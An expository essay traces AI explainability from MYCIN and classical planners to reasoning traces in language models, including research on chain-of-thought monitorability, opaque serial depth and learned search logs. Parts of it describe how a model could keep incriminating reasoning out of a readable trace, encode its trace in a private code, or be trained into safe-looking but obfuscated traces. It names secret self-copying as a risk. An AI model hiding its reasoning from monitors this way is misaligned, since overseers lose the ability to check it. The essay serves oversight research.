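Like planners of the period, the medical program MYCIN was readable. Developed at Stanford in the 1970s, it recommended treatment for infections by applying hundreds of if-then rules written with physicians, and it could display the rules behind any of its questions. In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the user to say whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The user types WHY, and MYCIN responds that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY shows the rule that uses this to decide whether the patient has received steroids, and a third shows the rule that links steroids to the bacteria that might be causing the patient's meningitis.

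The rules on the screen were the ones MYCIN was using, so its explanations passed the first of the three tests. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reported that when he tried to use these rules to teach medical students, he found that the program could not justify them. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. The drug binds to growing bone, which permanently discolours the teeth, and people don't want that. The rule linked the patient's age directly to the prohibition and left out these reasons. MYCIN didn't need them to give correct advice, since they are the same for every patient.

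A student who knows the rule against giving children tetracycline, but not the reason for it, can't tell when it would be right to break it. If a child's life depended on the drug, survival would matter more than discoloured teeth, but the student can see this only if they know that the rule is meant to protect teeth.

Clancey found that the strategy was missing too. MYCIN considered whether the infection was meningitis before it considered whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule's author had put the conditions in that order. The author may well have had a reason, but the program had no record of it. When several rules bore on the same question, MYCIN tried them in the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask about alcohol before steroids only because somebody had entered the alcohol rule first. Some conditions weren't medical evidence, but they looked the same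 on the screen as those that were. For example, one rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, to spare the user a silly question about a child.

One remedy is to write the reasons into the rules. Clancey tried something similar with MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. He described the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. A program then explained each rule by its place in this sequence. For example, its explanation for a rule about alcoholism was that alcoholic patients are more likely to inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and have weaker defences. But Clancey doubted that MYCIN should follow these steps to diagnose patients. A physician usually can't observe the route an organism took, and often infers it from the diagnosis.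 Experts worked from loose associations between findings and diseases, and many couldn't explain why their rules were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. An explanation that helps a student understand a rule may therefore describe reasoning that neither the expert nor the program uses.

Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey took a more modest view of such explanations. He wrote that in the 1970s his group had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret why somebody wrote a rule and improve the rule later.

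Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, tried to preserve the reasons behind a program's code by recording them while the program was being written. He worked on a program at MIT that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. The program could translate its code into English. If a patient's calcium level was high, it would explain that it had set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75. It could not explain why high calcium called for a lower dose, because the programmers had used that knowledge to write the code without including it. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The translations were also full of bookkeeping. In one explanation of how the program had dealt with a thyroid condition, most of the steps added items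 to lists or removed them.

Swartout's system, XPLAIN, wrote the digitalis program itself. It started from the goal of administering the drug and broke this down into smaller and smaller steps, using two bodies of knowledge. One contained medical facts about causes, such as that low potassium and digitalis each make abnormal heart rhythms more likely. The other contained general principles of treatment, including one that if a finding makes a drug's dangerous effect more likely, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present. XPLAIN matched this principle to the facts, wrote the code for checking potassium, and kept a record of the match. When a physician asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could use this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase the same risk.

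This is a stronger kind of explanation than text added afterwards. Swartout pointed out that programmers who write explanations separately can change the code and forget to update the text. XPLAIN recorded the reasons it had used to write the code. Those reasons passed the first test for the writing of the program, though the finished program didn't consult them when choosing a dose. People also had to state the medical facts and principles in a form a machine could use, which was more work than writing the rules. When Swartout described XPLAIN, it had reproduced major parts of the original program, but not all of it.

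### Names that promise too much

A reader who sees the word "meningitis" in a rule will naturally credit the program with some knowledge of meningitis. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, attacked this habit in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), where he called such labels wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether one could convince anybody that G0034 did some part of understanding. His examples included the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program from the late 1950s whose name, he thought, had caused a lot of needless excitement.

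A program with readable rules can lack even basic facts. MYCIN's rules named E. coli as a possible cause of bacterial meningitis, but as Clancey noted, its knowledge base nowhere stated that E. coli is a bacterium. Readable labels can also confuse experts. During Swartout's informal trials of the digitalis program, one user came to a question about whether the patient's renal function was stable. The patient's kidneys were working badly, but no worse than before, and the user couldn't tell whether that counted as stable. Swartout, who was in the room, said that it did.

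A planner's domain model loses less than most programs do under McDermott's test of replacing names with codes. If every name in the box problem becomes a code, a reader can still check the plan, but can't tell that it has anything to do with a box. The link between the symbol "door open" and an actual door depends on the camera, the motors and the people who wrote the software, and the planner can't check that link. Shakey's "open the door" was a wishful mnemonic in this sense, because it had no working routine behind it.

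### Do plans govern conduct?

The criticisms so far concern what a reader can learn from a plan or a rule. In the late 1980s several researchers raised a more basic objection, that plans don't control intelligent behaviour in the way planning research assumed. If they are right, a readable plan with clear reasons may still be a poor guide to what an agent will do.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources people use when they act, and that they don't determine the action in any strong sense. In her example, someone about to canoe through rapids may well stop above the falls and plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut back to the right. Once in the water, they respond to the current with whatever skills they have. Suchman also filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with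 a computerised help system for the first time. The system inferred which job they wanted to do and tracked their progress through a stored plan for it. But it could detect only a few events, such as someone pressing a button or opening a cover, and not the talk and puzzlement in between. Users could thus go wrong in ways that the system registered as normal progress.

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied for the symbolic tradition in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993). They argued that a system can manipulate symbols and still respond closely to its surroundings, and that the critics' alternative programs also used symbols. Shakey supports part of their reply. PLANEX tested its kernels against the current facts before each step, so it could skip, repeat or abandon parts of a plan. But Shakey, like the copier, could respond only to what its sensors picked up.

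In *What Are Plans For?* (1990), Philip Agre and David Chapman distinguished two ways of using a plan. An agent can run it as a computer runs a program, or use it as a person uses directions from a friend. "Turn left at the bakery" is useful to someone who can recognise a bakery, cross a road and notice that the pavement is closed. On the second view, most of the agent's work is relating the words to the situation, and the plan doesn't specify how to do that. The robot's paragraph about the shut door in the first section is more like directions from a friend than like Shakey's table. Their earlier program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It built no plan and chose each move from what was currently on the screen.

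Matthew Ginsberg had already attacked such approaches in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* (1989). An agent that doesn't plan ahead needs a suitable response ready for every situation. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million situations, and 40 allow more than a trillion. Ginsberg argued that in general no compact set of responses could cover them, so the agent would have to think about its particular problem when it arose. Chapman replied that real tasks have structure that a well-designed agent can exploit, and described a Pengi-style program that solved a block-stacking problem of Ginsberg's.

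The roboticist Rodney Brooks went furthest. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he proposed using "the world as its own model" and building robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected drink cans. According to Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand had grasped something. If a person put a can into the hand, the robot took it away just as if it had found the can itself. Herbert had no plan to read, so an observer who wanted to predict what it would do had to know all of its behaviours and how they interacted.

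In his reply, *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), David Kirsh accepted that much activity might work like this, but doubted that all of it could. An agent sometimes has to act on things it can't currently perceive, such as a future event or another agent's intentions, and Kirsh thought this required concepts and representations. For example, to fetch a box from behind a shut door, a robot needs a record of the box, because it can see only the door.

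Neither side won outright, but the critics established that the readable part of a robot's behaviour depends on a great deal that no plan describes. Later designers of planning systems largely accepted this. They put a planner above a second program that could react quickly to events, so the plan's effect now depended on that program as well.

### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA gave control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, to an onboard system of this type called Remote Agent. The system had three main parts. A planner turned high-level goals into a schedule of activities, an executive carried out the schedule, and a program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to work out what had failed.

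The experiment began on 17 May. Remote Agent made its own plans and correctly handled a simulated fault in which the camera would not switch off. The next day the ground team noticed that the spacecraft had not turned off its ion engine when the plan required it to, and they stopped the run. The plan and its model of the engine were correct. The fault was in the executive, where two threads (parts of a program that run side by side) were each waiting for the other to signal, so the command to turn off the engine never went out. The team ran a shorter scenario on 21 May and met the experiment's remaining objectives.

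The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only if events happen in an unlucky order. A thread checks whether a signal has arrived and, if it hasn't, goes to sleep until it does. If the signal comes in the interval between the check and the sleep, the thread misses it and may never wake up. Making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt prevents this, but the programmers had not done so in one place. Tests can easily miss such an error because the interval is so short.

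NASA researchers had found an error of the same form two years earlier, as Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (2000). In 1997 they examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that goes through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. It found five concurrency errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have caught them. The deadlock in flight occurred in a neighbouring part of the executive that the first analysis had not covered. After the failure, a second team used model checking on the suspect code and soon found the error.

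Anyone who read the plan on 18 May would have predicted that the engine would stop. To predict that it wouldn't, they would have needed the executive's code and the exact timing of its threads. The plan passed the first test because it selected the spacecraft's actions, and the planner's model defined its meaning. But it was incomplete because it didn't show how the executive, a layer built only to carry out the plan, could also affect what the spacecraft did.

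### Why planners gave way on open-ended tasks

Planners remained in use where the problem was narrow and valuable enough to justify the effort. Borgo and colleagues mention electricity grids, air traffic, mining and underwater robots. For open-ended tasks, such as helping an office worker with whatever comes up, researchers and companies largely chose learned systems over planners, partly because of the features that made plans readable.

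First, people had to write the domain model, which meant deciding which facts mattered, describing every action and then finding the mistakes. According to Krarup and colleagues' 2021 paper, when engineers introduced planning into automated drilling, users at first asked mainly about the model, to make sure it was correct, and only later about particular plans. Writing such a model is feasible for a drill, but nobody has written one for everything that might come up in an office. Language models can now draft parts of one, however.

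The models were also brittle, failing badly outside the cases their designers had foreseen. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called one source of this the qualification problem. A boat can carry people across a river only if it doesn't leak, has its oars, isn't chained to the bank and so on, and no list of such conditions is ever complete. His *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) gives a medical example. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of cholera long before then. A user could inspect every rule behind this advice, but none of the rules included the fact that the patient needed urgent treatment for the effects of the disease.

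Finally, search took a lot of computation. Finding a plan is PSPACE-complete even with plain facts, and it gets harder when actions take time or use up fuel. Optimal planning with time and numbers is undecidable, as Krarup and colleagues note, so no program can solve it in every case. A more detailed domain model makes plans more realistic but usually gives the planner more states to search. Designers therefore had to keep their models small, which left out more of what could go wrong. A trained network avoids the search when it acts, because it computes its next output directly from its input, and it needs no hand-written list of actions and effects. But it has no domain model in which an overseer could look up what a step means.

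## How does a written reasoning trace affect a model's answer?

A reasoning trace affects the model's answer as part of the network's input, alongside the prompt. No separate program executes the trace the way PLANEX executed Shakey's plans.

### One pass per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A transformer first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention combines information from each position and the positions before it, weighted by relevance. A small network then transforms each position's result separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for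 the next token. Each new token requires another pass through the layers.

A model has the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. If a model with 60 layers has to answer at once, it gets one pass through them to work out the first word of its answer. If it writes 500 tokens first, it goes through the layers 500 more times, and each pass can build on the tokens already written.

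The software stores some of the numbers computed at each layer for each earlier position in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. The pass that computes the answer can therefore use both the words of the trace and numbers that the network computed at each word's position. These numbers can include results that don't appear in the trace. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the text. If someone loaded the prompt and half a trace into a fresh copy of the model, it would continue as the original would have. But a person reading the same text can't recompute those numbers.

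### Two routes to the answer

The prompt can affect the answer in two ways:

- prompt → trace → answer
- prompt → answer

An arrow means that a change to the first item can change the second. The weights are the same in every run, so they don't appear in the graph, but they determine how strong each effect is.

Researchers can test whether a trace affects the answer by changing the trace and keeping the prompt the same. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports such an effect in three open models, including DeepSeek-R1. The experimenters inserted a hint into the trace, let the model continue, and counted how often the answer still contained an expected element. For each of 50 queries, they sampled 100 answers per model with and without each hint.

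The direct arrow from prompt to answer exists because the network reads the prompt as well as the trace when it produces the answer. The network also reads the prompt while it writes the trace, and it may store results at the trace's positions that the trace's words don't express. The answer can depend on these results, which count as part of the direct arrow because they would disappear if someone copied only the trace's words onto a different prompt.

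Mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of sailors whose diet affects whether they get scurvy. If we change their diet but hold their vitamin C intake fixed, any change in scurvy is a direct effect of the diet. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied the same idea to language models, with the reasoning trace in place of vitamin C.

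Suppose there are several boxes next door, and we write two versions of a request, one with a remark that the red box is probably right and one without it. We let the model write a trace for each version, then pair each request with each trace, which gives four combinations. The probabilities below are invented.

| Request that the model reads | Trace that it reads | Probability of taking the red box |
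|---|---|---|
| without the remark | written without the remark | 0.20 |
| with the remark | written without the remark | 0.30 |
| without the remark | written with the remark | 0.60 |
| with the remark | written with the remark | 0.80 |

The total effect is how much the remark changes the answer in normal use, when the model writes its own trace. The direct effect is how much the remark changes the answer when the trace stays as it would have been without the remark. The trace-mediated effect is how much the answer changes when the request doesn't contain the remark but the trace is the one the model writes after seeing it.

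- Total effect: 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60
- Direct effect: 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10
- Trace-mediated effect: 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

The direct and trace-mediated effects add up to 0.50, 0.10 less than the total. The missing 0.10 appears only when the remark and the changed trace occur together, perhaps because an argument for the red box is more persuasive when the request also mentions it. Some researchers avoid the gap by defining the mediated effect as the total minus the direct effect, which would be 0.50 here. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) uses this definition and warns that the parts then add up whatever the data are, so a matching sum is no evidence that the measurements are correct.

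A trace can carry an influence that it doesn't mention. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) used the combination in the third row of the table, with 40 traces in which a model gave an answer planted by a cue but never mentioned the cue. The experimenters cut each trace at every fourth sentence, attached the part before the cut to the same question without the cue, and sampled 30 answers. Because the cue was no longer in the prompt, any remaining shift towards the planted answer had to come through the trace.

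The relative size of the direct and trace-mediated effects varies with the hint and the model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the direct effect was usually larger for a hint in the question's metadata, but the trace-mediated effect was generally larger for a hint made of black squares. For Qwen-3-32B, the trace-mediated effect of the metadata hint was consistently negative, so the trace made the hinted answer less likely. If the two effects have opposite signs, the total can be close to zero even though the hint strongly affects the trace.

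### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer needs the trace for some tasks, because information inside the network can move from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, but not from higher layers to lower ones. When layer 10 processes the latest token, it can use what layer 9 computed for any earlier token, but not what layer 30 computed. A result from layer 30 can reach layer 10 only by influencing which token the model writes, because that token enters the next pass at the bottom layer. If a computation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform in one pass, some intermediate result has to go through the text.

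Korbak and colleagues conclude that, for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the trace as working memory and could not reach their answers without it. They distinguish this necessity from a tendency to reason in writing on tasks that the model could also do without writing. Such a tendency gives an overseer less assurance because training or instructions could remove it.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. In one task, the network received a list of rearrangements of five items and had to work out their combined result. Networks that wrote down the arrangement after each step could learn the task well. Without a trace, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

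The written steps also gave the networks more examples to learn from, which might have explained the difference. To check this, Li, Liu and colleagues trained other networks to output the same intermediate arrangements without ever taking them as input. These networks still did badly, so the benefit came from feeding the arrangements back in.

Korbak and colleagues' argument assumes, among other things, that the model is an ordinary transformer. According to work reviewed in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer, which runs its layers repeatedly before it writes a token, can match the serial power of a trace if it runs as many loops as the trace has steps. The argument also assumes that the task needs many successive steps. A person would probably combine a thousand rearrangements one after another, but a network could in principle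 combine them in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. The length of a human solution is therefore a poor guide to how much a network must write.

The argument supports oversight only if dangerous behaviour is also difficult in this sense. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, but call it an open question. They also accept that a trace can contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the network. A model that has to write down a long calculation may not have to write down why it is doing the calculation.

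### What extra tokens make possible

Complexity theory explains more exactly what a transformer gains by writing a trace. For example, a transformer may have to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. If it has a fixed number of layers and rounds every result to a fixed number of digits, it can't do this without a trace once the string is long enough. With a trace, it can write "odd" or "even" for each digit in turn, so each pass needs only the last word it wrote and the next digit.

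In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the gain depends on the length of the trace. The table combines their results with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. It covers transformers whose precision grows slowly with the input length *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, with gates that can take majority votes |
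| About log *n* | little or nothing more |
| About *n* | follow any finite-state machine, such as the odd-or-even counter |
| Any polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li, Liu and colleagues' proof shows how the tokens help. They have a transformer evaluate a circuit of simple logic gates by writing the value of one gate per token. At each step, attention fetches the two values the next gate needs, a layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as a token. That token then enters the first layer as input, just as the question did. They use this to explain other researchers' earlier finding that a model that writes only a row of dots does no better than one that answers at once. The dots add passes through the network but carry no results from one pass to the next.

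These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealised form of attention. Most experts believe that the first row contains fewer problems than the last, but nobody has proved it. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so a transformer can't do it in every case with a trace of polynomial length unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time. A trace of moderate length is enough to check a written plan, because checking takes a single pass through the plan's steps.

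### How much can happen between two tokens?

Those results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate the opaque serial depth of particular models. They define this as the length of the longest chain of operations that a system can perform without passing through something people can interpret. An operation takes at most two numbers, and operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time. Adding eight numbers, for instance, has a depth of three, because four sums can happen at once, then two, then one.

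If every written token counts as interpretable, the chain of uninterpretable operations can be no longer than one pass through the model. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the length adds 20 operations. Most of these operations are parts of long sums rather than steps of reasoning in the everyday sense. The bounds describe what the design allows, and a trained model may use a much shorter chain.

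Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of each vector, *S* is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the maximum depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920 operations between one token and the next. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, the whole computation could be up to about 49 million operations deep, but still at most 4,920 between consecutive tokens. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with a written trace whose depth exceeded 17,000.

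Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of choosing actions when their outcomes are uncertain. A model with a low bound would therefore struggle to do much planning of this kind in one pass. But the bound depends on counting tokens as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to stay the same even if training turns the trace into gibberish. It bounds how long the model can compute without writing, but a reader may still not understand what the model writes.

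### A memory that only the model needs to read

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, but they could also use abbreviations or a private code, as long as they could decipher it after the next reset. Someone else reading the board might misunderstand it.

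Their second example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program calculates each number from all the earlier ones, so it needs the written list, but the list doesn't show how it does the calculation. A different program could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well. Each program needs its list, but a reader who read the second list literally would get every number wrong.

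Reasoning models could in principle develop such codes because of how developers train them. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes a trace and an answer to a problem, and a scoring rule checks only the answer. For a prompt *x*, training tries to increase the expected reward:

Σ*z* Σ*y* *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) × *R*(*y*)

The sums run over all possible traces *z* and answers *y*. The first factor is the probability that the model writes the trace, the second is the probability that it then gives the answer, and *R*(*y*) is the reward, which depends only on the answer. If a model swapped "left" and "right" in all its traces, and also swapped how it used the two words when reading them, its answers and rewards would be the same. As with renaming "pick up" to "X7" in the robot's software, the behaviour doesn't depend on what a reader takes the label to mean.

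The formula gives the model no reason to keep to English or to leave it. Before this training, the model has learned to predict a huge amount of human writing, so it starts with roughly the usual meanings of words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that reasoning training has so far shaped traces less than this earlier stage, though this could change if developers do much more reasoning training. Sheffield and colleagues add a technical reason to expect the meanings to last. Because a program picks each token, training can't gradually adjust one pass's output to suit the next, as it adjusts the numbers inside the network. It can only make the tokens that the model tried more or less likely. These are good reasons to expect a trace to be mostly readable, but they don't guarantee that a particular sentence means what it appears to.

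Scoring only the answer can still affect the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that rewarding safe-looking answers can make traces look safe too. The model may generalise from writing safe-looking answers to writing safe-looking traces. A safe-looking trace may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so that training reinforces both.

### The three tests

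A model takes its reasoning trace as input for every later token, but it can also take its answer from the prompt. A particular sentence in the trace may affect the answer in some cases and not in others. To find out whether it did, someone has to change the sentence, or move the trace to another prompt, and run the model again. With a symbolic plan, they could work out by hand what deleting a line would do.

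The words in a reasoning trace don't have fixed meanings, because no domain model defines them. The language model learned to use a word such as "open" first from human writing and then from rewards for correct answers, and its use may be close to ours.

A written reasoning trace is also incomplete. The prompt can affect the answer without going through the trace, and each pass through the network can perform thousands of successive operations but add only one token to the text. Symbolic plans were incomplete too, but on Deep Space 1 the part left out of the plan was in code that people had written and could examine, whereas in a reasoning model it is in the trained network.

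## Does a planner's search trace keep its meaning when a model learns to write it?

The lines of a planner's search trace have exact definitions, so a program can reliably check every one, which isn't possible for an ordinary reasoning trace because nobody has defined its sentences exactly. Researchers have therefore trained language models to write search traces, then used a program to test whether each line is still true of the problem.

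### A* and its log

A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, is a search algorithm that finds a cheapest path from a start to a goal. The heuristic search described earlier explores whichever state seems closest to the goal. A* also counts the cost of reaching a state, and explores the state with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*

Here *g* is the exact cost from the start and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. In a maze of square cells, *h* can be the number of steps to the goal, ignoring walls.

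The program keeps an open list of cells it has found but not explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. At each step it moves the cell with the lowest *f* from the open list to the closed list. If that cell is the goal, the program follows the path back to the start and returns it as the plan. Otherwise it adds the cell's free neighbours to the open list, or lowers their *g* if it has found a shorter way to them. With this choice of *h*, the plan is always a shortest path.

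Suppose a robot has to get from cell 1 to cell 3 in a corridor whose cells are numbered 0 to 3. The program prints "create" when it adds a cell to the open list and "close" when it moves one to the closed list. The next two numbers are the cell's column and row, and the numbers marked "c" are *g* and *h*.

| Log | *f* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| create 1 0 c0 c2 | 2 | the start joins the open list |
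| close 1 0 c0 c2 | 2 | the program explores the start |
| create 0 0 c1 c3 | 4 | it finds the cell on the left |
| create 2 0 c1 c1 | 2 | it finds the cell on the right |
| close 2 0 c1 c1 | 2 | it explores the right-hand cell, because 2 is less than 4 |
| create 3 0 c2 c0 | 2 | it finds the goal |
| close 3 0 c2 c0 | 2 | it reaches the goal and stops |

The plan is to go right twice. If the fifth line were "close 0 0 c1 c3", the log would be invalid, because a cell with a lower *f* was still on the open list. A line that created a cell inside a wall would also be invalid.

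A* keeps its two lists whether or not it prints a log. A language model that has learned to write the log has only the maze description and the tokens it has written so far. It might use those tokens as its lists, or it might have learned only that text of this general form comes before a plan.

### Training on correct logs

In 2024, Lehnert and colleagues trained Searchformer, a transformer that writes an A* log and then a plan. A successor, Dualformer, learned from logs with some steps removed. These shortened logs no longer matched any possible run of A*, yet Dualformer did better than models trained on full logs. Both projects measured how good the plans were, but neither checked whether the logs were correct.

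In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) built a program to check the logs. It replays each log line by line, keeping its own open and closed lists, and rejects the log if it contains an illegal step or never closes the goal. They ran it on logs from Searchformer's own models and found many correct plans that came after invalid logs.

They then trained new models from random weights, so the models had never learned any English. Each problem was a 30 by 30 grid with a start and a goal. A plan counted as valid if every move led to a free neighbouring cell and the last one reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest route. The training set had 50,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces random mazes without loops. The models used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which left about 380 million weights.

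Some models learned to write only the plan, and others learned to write the correct A* log before the plan. A third group learned from swapped logs, where each maze came with its own correct plan but another maze's log. Stechly and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 mazes of each of five types, four of which the models had not seen in training.

| Type of maze | Valid plans, no log | Valid plans, correct logs | Share of those plans with a valid log | Valid plans, swapped logs |
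|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 4.0% | 50.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 2.1% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 51.9% |
| Depth-first (long corridors) | 2.8% | 30.8% | 82.1% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard (caves with loops) | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| Searchformer's own type | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

On Wilson mazes, the model that learned from correct logs mostly wrote logs that were true of the maze. About 24 of its 501 valid plans came after an invalid log. Valid plans were much less likely to come with valid logs on the caves, where only one of its 25 valid plans came after a valid log. The model also sometimes wrote a valid log and then an invalid plan, which A* can't do because it reads the plan off its closed list.

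### Logs from the wrong maze

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, because they had learned to describe some other maze. They still planned about as well on Wilson mazes as the models trained on correct logs. The gap was 1.5 percentage points, or 15 mazes in a thousand, which could easily be chance. On the caves, the models trained on swapped logs produced about ten times as many valid plans as the others.

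The log's content therefore can't explain why writing a log raised accuracy from 4% to about 50%. Stechly and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens work as a prompt augmentation, a string that makes the model more likely to solve the task, whatever the string means to people:

*P*(correct | task + extra tokens) > *P*(correct | task)

Stechly and colleagues compare this to the strings of apparent gibberish that can make a language model ignore its safety training. The comparison is a guess about the cause, and the formula only restates the effect. The extra tokens also give the network more passes to compute, and earlier experiments found that meaningless filler tokens can help with tasks that can be split into parallel parts. Stechly and colleagues did not test whether solving mazes is such a task.

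It's also unclear why the model trained on swapped logs did better on the caves. It may have learned to ignore the content of its logs, so that errors in them hurt it less. The model trained on the original logs would then have scored lower because it relied on logs it couldn't write correctly. Testing this would require editing the logs as the models write them.

The journal version of *Beyond Semantics*, by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026), adds further training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for the same problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The models solved more problems afterwards, but their logs were no more likely to be valid. The length of their logs also had little to do with how much computation the problem required, whereas a real A* log gets longer with every cell the program explores.

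### Arithmetic that a program can check

In the mazes, a log about the wrong problem was as useful as a correct one. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test on school arithmetic and got a different result. It used iGSM, a program by other researchers that writes word problems and records which quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut), each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. A correct trace works out one quantity per sentence. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the numbers start again from 0 after 22.

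The program checks that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. In the manatee problem, a trace fails if it adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea, even though there are 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands.

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 23. They swapped traces between problems, and they also shuffled the words in the opening sentences of some training traces. The shuffling kept the names and numbers, but a reader could no longer tell which number belonged to which name.

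| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

These are percentages of correct answers. A program that always answered 0 would get about 15%, because a single zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero.

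The swapped traces did not help here. Models that learned from them solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but models that wrote no trace did too, and scored slightly higher overall. On problems longer than those in training, neither group did much better than always answering 0. Puduppully and colleagues attribute the difference from the maze results to the fact that the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, while longer arithmetic problems need more steps in a row. This agrees with the previous section's argument that a transformer has to write down intermediate results once a calculation is too long for one pass.

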